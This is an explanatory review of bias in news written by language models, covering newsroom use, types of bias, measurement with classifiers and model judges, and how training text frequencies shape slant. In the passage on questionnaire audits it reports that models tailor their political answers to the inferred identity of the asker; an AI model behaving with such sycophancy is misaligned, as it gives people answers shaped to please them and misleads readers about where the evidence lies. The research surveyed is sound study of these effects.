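# Bias in News Text Generated by Language Models: Sources, Measurement, Effects and Remedies

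## What counts as bias in a news text written by a language model

A news text written by a language model, whether an article, headline, summary or answer about current events, is biased if it treats the people or positions in it unfairly. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue a text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. A biased text may favor one political side, which researchers usually call slant, or it may misrepresent a group of people. A text can be biased even if every sentence in it is true, so fact-checking alone cannot show that it is fair.

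### Three ways models produce news

Newspapers use models to draft articles, though few tell their readers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from a model, to check 186,507 articles published by 1,528 American newspapers from June to September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 11.7% for health stories and 4.3% for stories on conflict and war. These figures depend on the detector, which cannot show whether a model wrote an article of mixed authorship or only polished it. Generated text also reaches reporters through press releases, even if they write every word of their stories themselves. In *Nearly 50% of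 press releases are now AI-written*, a study by Pangram's maker, Aerts (2026) estimates that 48% of releases on the distribution service PR Newswire contained generated text in June 2026, up from 22% in August 2025.

Models also summarize published journalism, often in a few bullet points above the story. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of nine countries in which 20% of respondents had seen such a summary in the past week.

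The third use is answering questions. A search engine or chatbot fetches pages that seem relevant, a step called retrieval, and the model writes a reply from them. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search results in the past week, on any subject. Only 9% across six countries deliberately use AI to get news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Many of them read only the reply. Across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often click through from AI to the original source.

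### How a model arrives at its words

All three uses rely on the same process. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues a passage in the style of its training text. Post-training then adjusts the base model using example answers and people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Often a second program, the reward model, learns to imitate those judgments and guides the rest of the training. When somebody makes a request, the model receives a prompt containing the request, any standing instructions from the company running the service, and any documents supplied, such as an article to summarize or pages found by a search. The model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text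 and repeats the calculation. Many current models write working notes in the same way before they start the answer. Each word changes the probabilities of later words, so a story that opens by calling a law "controversial" is more likely to go on to quote its opponents. A slant can come from the training text, the raters' preferences, the supplied documents or the wording of the request, and readers can seldom tell which from the finished story.

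### Objectivity and fairness

Journalists use "objective" in two senses. The older one describes a method of checking claims before printing them, naming who made them, and separating events from opinions about them. ISOJ's *Objectivity is Not Neutrality* (2021) reproduces a talk in which Tom Rosenstiel, then head of the American Press Institute, traced this idea to the years after the First World War. In 1920 Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz published a study of how *The New York Times* had covered the Russian Revolution, and found what they called "unconscious bias". The reformers of that period concluded that no reporter could be personally objective, so they asked for objective reporting procedures instead. Rosenstiel's book with Bill Kovach states the same principle as "the method is objective, not the journalist", a line quoted in Nieman Reports' *An Argument Why Journalists Should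 Not Abandon Objectivity*.

In the other sense, the word describes a result, a neutrally worded text that shows no preference. Critics mostly attack this sense. According to the Prindle Institute (2021), an ethics center, they object that a perfectly objective stance is impossible, so a journalist who pretends to have one claims an authority that nobody has. The journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones shares this objection but still asks for "objectivity of method" when reporters establish facts, for instance by interviewing several witnesses to an event.

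A language model easily produces neutral wording, but a model that drafts from a prompt alone has interviewed nobody and checked nothing. Retrieval partly fills this gap by letting the model compare documents and attribute claims to them, but only to the documents that the search returned. Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram labeled as generated. A calm tone is modest evidence of care in a reporter's copy and much weaker evidence in a model's.

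Fairness concerns the people and positions in the story. A fair report describes a person's view in a way that person would recognize, includes the reply to an accusation, and holds each side to the same standard. A report can be neutrally worded and still be unfair, for example if it describes an accusation but omits the denial. Fairness does not require giving each side equal space, and it allows a reporter to describe a position accurately and then add that the evidence is against it.

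### The forms that bias takes

The most useful distinction for generated text, between lexical and informational bias, comes from a study of human journalism. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) presents BASIL, a dataset covering 100 news events, with one article on each from Fox News, *The New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators, who did not know which outlet had published each article, marked every passage that tended to sway readers' feelings about the main people or groups in the story. Lexical bias comes from the wording, and an editor can remove it by changing a word while keeping the meaning. Informational bias comes from the content, when a sentence conveys information "tangential, speculative, or as background to the main event" that pushes the reader toward an opinion, even though it may be true.

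The annotators marked 1,727 passages, of which 72.3% were informational. Almost half of those (48.7%) were inside quotation marks, where the bias comes from the outlet's choice of speaker rather than its own wording. The annotators found the job hard. Before they discussed their markings, two people's informational passages overlapped with a score of only 0.34, where 1 is full agreement, and their lexical passages with a score of 0.14. When they could not decide whether a detail was relevant or slanted, they checked the other two outlets' articles and took the detail to be relevant if either article included it. A program or person reading a single generated text cannot make that comparison. The proportions come from articles by human reporters at three outlets and may not hold for models.

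BASIL's markings also have a blind spot, since nobody can underline a fact that is missing. Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, class omission and informational bias together as two kinds of "spin", and it makes sense to let the one term cover both what a text adds and what it leaves out. Their taxonomy, which grew out of a review of research from 2019 to 2022, has four main branches:

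- Linguistic bias covers loaded words and also quieter devices, such as verbs that vouch for a statement or hedges that weaken it.
- Text-level bias covers what a single article includes, omits or criticizes.
- Reporting-level bias is a matter of which events get coverage and how much. A chatbot that answers a request for "today's news" makes this choice every time.
- Cognitive bias belongs to the reader. Opposing camps tend to rate the same article as biased against their own side, so complaints from both directions do not show that a text is balanced, and complaints from one do not show that it is slanted.

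Framing spans these branches. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) quotes and applies the standard definition, which Robert Entman gave in 1993. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. Equivalency framing presents the same information in logically equivalent forms, such as "quitting smoking lengthens your life" and "continuing to smoke shortens your life". Emphasis framing stresses different facts, such as the danger to the smoker or to the smoker's family. News mostly contains emphasis framing, and no writer can avoid it, because a 300-word story has to put something first. It becomes a bias when the same emphasis recurs and always makes one side's reading seem the natural one.

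A stereotyped portrayal describes individuals through traits that the writer or the writer's sources assume their group has. Spinde and colleagues give an example from psychology: a witness who sees one man hit another can report that "A is punching B" or that "A is aggressive". The second version presents an act as a character trait. A writer who uses the verb for some groups and the adjective for others is stereotyping, even without using an insult. Some stereotyping is visible only across many articles. Spinde and colleagues cite a finding that news stories quote women more often on lifestyle and health care, and men more often on business and politics.

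False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence is not equal. It is an awkward problem for automatic systems because the usual remedies for slant, neutral wording and equal space, cause it. It occurs in real summaries as well as in invented ones like the last of the three below.

### One event in three versions

Suppose the council of Eastmere, an invented town, votes 6–3 to keep a shelter for asylum seekers open for two more years. The shelter houses 80 people and costs the town $1.2 million a year. Eleven of them work at the local hospital, whose manager calls them "the best hires we made this year". A petition to close the shelter has 900 signatures, and its organizer says thefts nearby have risen. The mayor says they have fallen, and police records show a drop from 212 to 174 in the shelter's first year. The three reports below use only these facts.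 The words that slant the first report are in italics.

> Eastmere's council *rammed through* a two-year extension for the town's *controversial* shelter on Tuesday, *brushing aside* the 900 people who had signed a petition to close it. The vote was 6–3. The shelter, home to 80 asylum seekers, *swallows* $1.2 million a year. Eleven of the residents work at the local hospital, whose manager *insists* they are "the best hires we made this year". The petition's organizer says thefts nearby have risen. The mayor says they have fallen, and police records, *for what they are worth*, show a drop from 212 thefts to 174 in the first year.

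The report's word choice is biased against the shelter. All the facts are present, and an editor could fix the wording in a minute without adding or cutting any.

> Eastmere's council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to keep the town's shelter for asylum seekers open for two more years. Eleven of the shelter's residents work at the local hospital, whose manager calls them "the best hires we made this year". Police records show that thefts near the shelter fell from 212 to 174 in its first year.

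The second report favors the shelter without using any loaded words. It omits the cost and the petition, and it quotes only a satisfied employer, whose words contain all the praise. This selection frames the shelter as a supply of good workers, which is informational bias.

> Eastmere's council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to keep the town's shelter for asylum seekers open for two more years. The shelter houses 80 people and costs $1.2 million a year. Residents disagree about its effect on safety. The organizer of a petition for closure, which has 900 signatures, says thefts nearby have risen. The mayor says they have fallen.

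The third report is falsely balanced because it leaves out the police records, which settle the dispute. It still looks the most balanced of the three, with one sentence for each side and almost no adjectives. It would be just as easy to add a stereotyped portrayal to any of the three. If a court had convicted one of the 80 residents of shoplifting, a report could stereotype them all by truthfully mentioning the conviction and describing no other resident.

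### Biased compared with what?

Bias is measured against a baseline, and studies of generated news use three: a human-written article on the same event, the source text the model worked from, and an even split of views. The choice of baseline can change whether a text counts as biased. For example, on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), a newspaper column that argues for closing the Eastmere shelter might score +0.6, a model's summary of the column also +0.6, and a reporter's own story about the vote +0.1. The summary is unbiased compared with the column but leans right compared with the reporter's story.

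| Baseline | Baseline's score | Summary's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text (the column) | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Human article on the same event | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Even split of views | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

A faultless summary of an opinion column still gives readers only one side of the argument if nothing indicates that the source was opinion.

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 1,000 news articles already labeled left, center or right. When told to be faithful to the original, even the best model, Grok 4, matched the source's label only 44% of the time. Across the whole experiment, most of the mismatched summaries were labeled center. This shift is an improvement if summaries should balance left and right, but not if they should preserve the source's slant. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which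 was done by another language model, and Kennedy and colleagues treat the labels as a practical reference, not as the truth about each article.

None of the baselines is free of bias. Fan and colleagues counted an average of 5.8 biased passages per human-written article, and *The New York Times*, the middle outlet of their three, had slightly more than the other two, partly because its articles were longer. A model that matches the human press therefore matches its slant too. The source text is the right standard for a summary, but a summary that is faithful to a press release will repeat any slant in it. An even split leaves open what to split evenly, since parliamentary seats, poll answers and specialists' judgments can all divide differently on the same question. The third Eastmere report also meets the even-split standard, and only a comparison with the police records would reveal what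 is wrong with it.

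## How bias in generated news is measured

Researchers tested the political opinions of language models before they tested the slant of their writing. They gave the models questionnaires designed for people and used the answers to place each model on a political scale, usually left of center. This method is easy to use and still common, but newsrooms don't use models to answer questionnaires. Scoring the articles themselves comes closer to what editors and readers need to know, but it requires a tool that can recognize slant in news text, and the tools available so far make many mistakes.

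### Why questionnaires are a poor guide to news

A popular questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Many models do not pick one, so researchers add an instruction that forces a choice. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found such instructions in ten of the twelve studies they reviewed.

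When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each proposition instead of asking how it "perceives" it, the model's position on the test moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When they asked for free text, such as a blog post, instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. News articles are also free text, so a model's reporting could differ from its questionnaire score in a similar way. The researchers ran these tests in January 2024, on models that developers have since replaced.

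Newer models still adjust their answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 questions that most divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans in 70–77% of cases. That figure fell to 14–43% when an added sentence introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when it introduced a progressive Democrat. When the researchers asked the models to describe the person behind the plain questionnaire, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. Models would infer a different person from a request to draft 400 words on a council meeting, so their political lean might differ when they write news.

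*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to abstract questions with their votes on concrete decisions. The answers of 66 models to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referenda after receiving the government's summary of each, and most of them agreed best with center and center-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (correlation −0.25), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

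Scores near the middle are especially hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. In their design, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option averages zero on both axes, as a consistent centrist might. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that further training moved models' scores about equally whether the training text was political or neutral.

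*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass test because models lean in the same direction across many different questionnaires, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the leftward lean under the usual wording is real. But these findings don't establish whether the lean also appears in a news story about, for example, a budget vote, where nobody has asked for the model's opinion. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing the writing itself under conditions close to real use, and limiting any conclusion to those conditions.

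### A worked method: the political shift

For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) started from NEWSROOM, a collection of 1.3 million articles from 38 outlets. Each article comes with a summary by the outlet's journalists or editors. They sorted the articles by subject and kept the 300 with the longest summaries in each of seven topics: politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and, as a control, sport. They chose long summaries because the summary would be a model's only information about the event.

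The researchers put each of the 2,100 summaries into three prompts. One asked for the 250-word body of "a news article" with that summary, and the other two asked for "a left-wing news article" and "a right-wing news article". Nine models answered all three prompts for each summary, producing 56,700 articles. Four were base models (GPT-2, Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2), which received the request as the opening of a text to continue. The other five had post-training (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma Instruct, Mistral Chat and Llama 2-Chat). The researchers regenerated texts that were too short or repetitive, or that contained warnings. They also deleted political labels that the articles had carried over from the prompts, because these could have revealed the intended slant.

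They then scored every article, human and generated, with ideology classifiers, programs that estimate how probable it is that a text is left, center or right. Two subtractions turn these probabilities into a measure of bias:

> political score = probability of right − probability of left
>
> political shift = score of the generated article − score of the matching human article

A negative shift means that the model's version leans further left than the journalist's, and a positive one that it leans further right. Here is an invented pair:

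| | Left | Center | Right | Political score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human article | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 |
| Generated article | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35 |
| Political shift | | | | −0.35 − (−0.05) = −0.30 |

The second subtraction is useful because it removes anything that shifts the human and generated versions' scores equally. If a classifier places every text 0.10 too far left, the error cancels out. So does the effect of the subject, since a story about a union's complaint may score left whether a person or a model writes it.

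Errors that affect only one of the two texts do not cancel. If a classifier associates smooth, formal prose with left-leaning newspapers, and models write smooth, formal prose, every pair will show a leftward shift unrelated to politics. Length causes a similar problem, because the classifiers could process about 2,000 characters at a time, which covered a typical generated article but only a quarter of the longest human ones. The score also ignores the center probability. An article with probabilities of 0.05 left, 0.90 center and 0.05 right scores zero, and so does one with 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, although the classifier is confident that the first is centrist and uncertain whether the second is left or right.

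With the neutral prompt, the generated articles were on average to the left of the human ones. GPT-4 shifted furthest, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. The base models moved only slightly left and did not respond consistently when asked for left-wing or right-wing news. Most models with post-training did respond. The left-wing prompt moved them clearly to the left, but the right-wing prompt moved most of them only to about the center. Llama 2-Chat produced right-leaning articles when asked, and Gemma Instruct stayed close to the human baseline with every prompt.

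The shift also varied by topic. Under the neutral prompt, politics showed by far the largest leftward shift. Under the left-wing prompt, politics and business hardly shifted, and religion shifted most. The nine models date from 2019 to early 2024, so these results describe an earlier generation. Trhlik and Stenetorp expected the direction of the bias to hold up better than its exact size.

### Labels that belong to the outlet

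A classifier learns from labeled articles, which most studies take from AllSides, an American company that rates the political leaning of news outlets and individual articles. For *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues assembled a collection of 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, which Trhlik and Stenetorp later used, as did Kennedy and colleagues. Only 1,080 of the articles (3.11%) have a different label from their outlet.

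A program can label nearly all articles correctly by recognizing the outlet. It might learn that short paragraphs and a certain date format mean "right" because one conservative site writes that way. To prevent this, Baly and colleagues deleted the names of authors and outlets from the text and tested their classifiers on twelve outlets that were not in the training data. A generated article comes from no outlet, so a classifier that has learned house styles will assign it to whichever side's publications it resembles in style.

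The choice of classifier also affects the measured bias. Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two classifiers, POLITICS and RoBERTa, on the same labels from AllSides and a German collection. On test articles, POLITICS erred toward the left and RoBERTa toward the right. The researchers sensibly averaged the two because the average erred least, but they could confirm this only on human-written articles with known labels, since generated articles have none.

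"Center" is the least clear of the three labels. Baly and colleagues use it for articles with a centrist ideology, not for articles with no political slant, such as match reports. The annotation instructions in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) put articles with no ideological bias in the center class. They also exclude any view that the author merely quotes or describes. Excluding these views is fair to the reporter, but it hides any bias in the choice of whom to quote. A story about a shelter could count as center even if it quoted only the shelter's supporters.

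### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model to label the text instead of training a classifier. Such a model judge needs only a prompt and can handle subjects and styles that no labeled collection covers. Trhlik and Stenetorp used five of their nine models this way. Each judge had to list clues in the article, reason from them and give a label, scored as −1 for left, 0 for center and +1 for right. The best evidence for the method is that GPT-3.5 matched the AllSides label on 59.8% of test articles, compared with about a third for random guessing, and outperformed the classifiers Baly and colleagues had trained for the task.

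The judges' ratings confirmed the broad result, a leftward shift in most post-trained models and little in base models, but differed on the size of the shift. Trhlik and Stenetorp compared the judges by subtracting the average shift across all five from the shift each one reported. Llama 2-Chat rated other models' articles well to the right of where the other judges did, and its own articles even further right. The two Mistral judges rated articles further left than average. Each judge also found the same bias in its own articles as in the articles overall, but more of it, which makes a model a poor choice for judging its own writing.

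A model used as a judge may get the direction of bias right but exaggerate its size. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 AllSides articles, labeled by human experts and by models on a scale from 0 (left) to 2 (right), to estimate how much warmth toward a politician shifts an article's label. Moving from a fairly cool to a fairly warm article about Donald Trump shifted the experts' labels 0.135 to the right, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The same change shifted GPT-4o-mini's labels by 0.255 and Llama 3.3's by 0.316, apparently because the models relied more heavily on warmth as a simple cue. Across topics, the models inflated such effects two- to threefold, so a large shift measured by a model judge may be moderate by human standards.

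Training GPT-4o-mini on AllSides labels brought its effects close in size to the human ones. It also raised the model's macro-F1 from 0.50 to 0.72. Macro-F1 measures labeling accuracy, giving each label equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. Part of that gain could again come from the model recognizing outlets.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) added stricter rules to a prompt for rating the tone of Albanian news. Contradictory ratings disappeared, but the share of articles that received any rating fell from 52% to 37%.

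### Nine models as judges and writers

The January 2026 study by Kennedy and colleagues tested newer models in both roles. In the first part, nine models labeled 12,000 AllSides articles, split evenly among left, center and right. Each model received the headline, the text and a few labeled examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.462, followed by GPT-5 at 0.448. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

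The weakness is clearer in Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for full agreement. Claude matched the AllSides label on 48.0% of the articles, while chance agreement with three equally common labels is 33.3%. Its kappa is its improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (48.0 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 0.22. Ministral 3, with a kappa of 0.003, matched the labels about as often as expected by chance. All the commercial models, and three of the four open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), used the label "center" too often. This is the center default, a tendency to write centrist text, or to label text as centrist, whatever the input.

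The second part was the summary experiment described earlier, which used 1,000 other articles. Besides the instruction to be faithful to the original, each model received instructions to write from the left, from the center and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro alone labeled all the summaries. The table gives each commercial model's labeling score from the first part and the share of its summaries that received the intended label. For faithful summaries, the intended label is that of the original article.

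| Model | Labeling (macro-F1) | Faithful | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.462 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.448 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.433 | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0.398 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.289 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |

Summaries that missed their target were again usually labeled center and seldom given the opposite side's label. Every model in the table missed more often on right-wing summaries than on left-wing ones. The open-weight models did far worse on right-wing summaries, and none hit the target more than 17% of the time.

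These percentages depend on both how the models wrote and how Gemini labeled the results, and the study cannot fully separate the two. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the nine writers, and in the first part it had labeled human articles with a kappa of only 0.205. On a balanced sample, this corresponds to matching the AllSides label about 47% of the time, so even a "summary" that copied the original word for word would have matched its label in only about 47% of cases. The 41–44% for faithful summaries is only slightly lower, which is weak evidence that the models changed the slant. The comparison is rough because the two parts used different articles and prompts, but labeling the 1,000 originals with the same judge would have settled whether the slant changed.

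The steered summaries are better evidence. Gemini labeled 95% of Grok's left-wing summaries and 83% of its right-wing ones as intended, so it could detect strong slant. It labeled half of DeepSeek's left-wing summaries as something else, most likely because their slant was mild. Gemini is weaker at detecting the subtler slant of ordinary news, which is the kind found in most generated news.

### What the center default does to a finding of "neutral"

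If the writing model and the judge both tend toward the center, a "center" label can mean either that the text is balanced or that the judge missed its slant. Suppose a model writes 100 articles: 40 lean left, 40 are centrist and 20 lean right. Scoring left as −1, center as 0 and right as +1 gives an average of −0.20. A judge that detects only three in ten of the slanted articles and labels the rest center would count 82 centrist articles and an average of −0.06, so a researcher might well report that the model is close to neutral.

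The default can also create a slant. Suppose another model's articles are perfectly balanced, but the judge recognizes 80% of left-leaning articles and only 30% of right-leaning ones.

| | Left | Center | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, actual articles | 40 | 40 | 20 | −0.20 |
| Labels from a judge that misses 70% of all slant | 12 | 82 | 6 | −0.06 |
| Second model, actual articles | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
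| Labels from a judge that misses mostly right-wing slant | 24 | 67 | 9 | −0.15 |

The numbers are invented, but the second case could occur in practice. The lower scores for right-wing summaries in Kennedy and colleagues' study may mean that models write weaker right-wing text, or that Gemini is worse at recognizing it. Pairing each generated article with a human one does not solve the problem, because if the judge labels both as center, the measured shift is zero even if they differ greatly.

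A finding that generated news is neutral is weak evidence unless the researchers show that their judge can detect a slant. They can test this by mixing in articles with a known, mild slant and reporting how many the judge catches in each direction. They should also publish how many articles were labeled left, center and right, because an average of zero can come from 100 centrist articles or from 50 on each side.

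### Designing a sound test

Pairing each generated text with another text on the same event remains the best starting point, because without the second text nobody can separate the model's slant from the subject's. The comparison can also use more than one human article. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote neutral summaries of center-leaning reports on 1,018 political events, and the researchers measured whether each summary was more similar to a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet's article on the same event. Gemini's summaries were closer to the right-leaning articles, and GPT's were slightly closer to the left-leaning ones. This method doesn't need a classifier to define "left", but a summary may resemble an outlet's article only because of its style.

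Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. The commercial models that Kennedy and colleagues tested, apart from DeepSeek, largely agreed in their labels, including the wrong ones, so a panel of three of them would catch fewer errors than three independent judges would. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 would be more useful additions, because they scored nearly as well as some commercial models but gave noticeably different labels. A model should not judge its own writing, although Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) used models this way deliberately in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*. They had seven models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each topic, then choose between the two with the order shuffled and the original prompts hidden. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, with rates ranging from 52% to 76%. This shows which of two openly partisan articles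 a model prefers, which may partly depend on which is better written. It does not show which way the model leans when it isn't told to take a side.

People have to check model judges on the exact task the models will perform. In Röttger, Hinck and colleagues' *IssueBench* (2025), a test of the stance models take when they write about political issues, two researchers first labeled 500 generated texts by hand and disagreed on only 14. The team then tried 13 models as judges and kept the best, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on a scale of five stances plus refusals, far above the 0.462 of the best model on left, center and right. The scores are not strictly comparable because the tests used different texts, but stance is also easier to judge, since a text's position on a named policy is usually explicit while its overall ideology is a matter of interpretation. Human checks matter more for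 subtler properties, such as framing. When Kunjar and colleagues tested models on identifying frames in 3,314 American articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic, trained human coders consistently did better.

Human checkers should label the text before they see the model's answer, so that their check is independent. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to label news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and its reasons. Participants became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label was reliable, and those given a detailed explanation had about three times the odds of switching their answer as those given a brief one. Simulated readers also cannot replace real ones. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) found that models overestimated how well their own rewrites of partisan headlines worked on people.

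Human and model judges should both work without knowing where a text came from. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) documents that an outlet's name can change a model's label even when the headline has no political content. Outlet names influence people too. In a study of generated news, hiding the source means removing bylines, outlet names and any trace of the prompt, and not telling the judge which of two texts a model wrote.

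A finding of bias should be stated with its baseline. Trhlik and Stenetorp report that GPT-4 leans left, meaning left of the journalists who covered the same events. Their design uses paired texts, several judges and an explicit baseline. They checked ten articles per model for faults, but reported no systematic human labels of slant to check the scores against. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on one judge and collected no new human labels.

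A test that met all these conditions would still find only the bias that its labels describe. Labels of left, center and right don't measure gender or racial bias, which researchers usually study by counting words, or how biased a text seems to its readers. Developers' own tests of even-handedness instead measure whether a model treats matching requests from the two political sides alike. Left–right labels would also miss the false balance in the third Eastmere report, which most judges would correctly place at the center of that scale.

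## How the text a model learns from gives it a slant

By default, a language model uses the wording that was most common in similar passages of its training text. If one side of a dispute wrote more of those passages, or repeated itself more, the model will tend to write as that side does, even if no developer intended it. There is good evidence that this happens with stereotypes and government propaganda. The evidence is weaker for the left–right slant of ordinary news, where most of it is correlational.

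### From frequency to wording

In pretraining, a program gives the model part of a real passage, checks the probability the model assigned to the word that came next, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is large when the model considered the word improbable.

Suppose 1,000 passages in the training text contain the phrase "a shelter for", followed by the neutral term "asylum seekers" in 700 of them and the loaded term "illegal migrants" in 300. If the model gives "asylum seekers" a probability of p and "illegal migrants" the rest, its average penalty is

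> −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln (1 − p)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives "asylum seekers" a probability of p = 0.5, and 0.76 if p = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7, which is the term's share of the passages. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, whether or not a term is fair.

Generated articles can be more one-sided than the training text. Many services use a setting called temperature to control how often a model picks less probable words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word as often as its probability implies. A lower temperature favors more probable words by raising every probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word.

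| "Illegal migrants" in the training passages | In articles at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |

At temperature 0, a change from 45% to 55% in the training passages would switch every article from one term to the other.

A model chooses words according to how often they appear in training passages that resemble the one it is writing. If writers who mention theft use the loaded term more often, a story that opens with thefts near the shelter is more likely to contain it. Context affects the choice of facts in the same way. If most training articles about shelters go on to discuss crime, a generated article probably will too, which is informational bias even if it contains no loaded words. Context may also explain why the base models in Trhlik and Stenetorp's tests wrote news only slightly to the left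 of the journalists' versions. A prompt that reads like the start of a news story makes the model follow the habits of news writers more than those of other writers on the web.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether stereotypes in models are linked to how often words occur together in their training text. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded which one each model rated more probable. They then measured how much more often than chance words like "Italy" and "lazy" occurred together in samples of the models' training text. Where the text favored the stereotype more strongly, the models tended to as well. This correlation was absent before training began and significant from the first 2,000 steps, when the models' general command of language was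 also improving. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, whose training text is public, stereotyping rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level.

Word counts don't fully explain a model's stereotypes. Models trained on the same text from different random starting points differed by up to 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, though their overall scores were close. Training on a mix of two collections of text could also produce more stereotyping than training on either alone. The models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the tests covered stereotypes of groups, not party politics.

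### The political lean of training text

Few developers publish their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose developers did. The figures here come from the 2026 version of the study. The researchers randomly sampled documents from four pretraining collections and excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, which left between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each collection. They also examined two datasets used in OLMo 3's post-training, one of example answers and one of preferences between answers.

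Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labeled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model called a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one chose left and the other right, Gemma's label counted.

| Text | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
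| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferences | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text made up an average of 5.4% of the pretraining samples and about 2.5% of the post-training sets. Even a small share can matter, because a model writing about an asylum shelter relies mostly on passages about similar subjects. Topics also differed partly by political leaning. Racial minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing were prominent in left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity and gun laws in right-leaning ones. A model's default slant could therefore differ from one news topic to the next.

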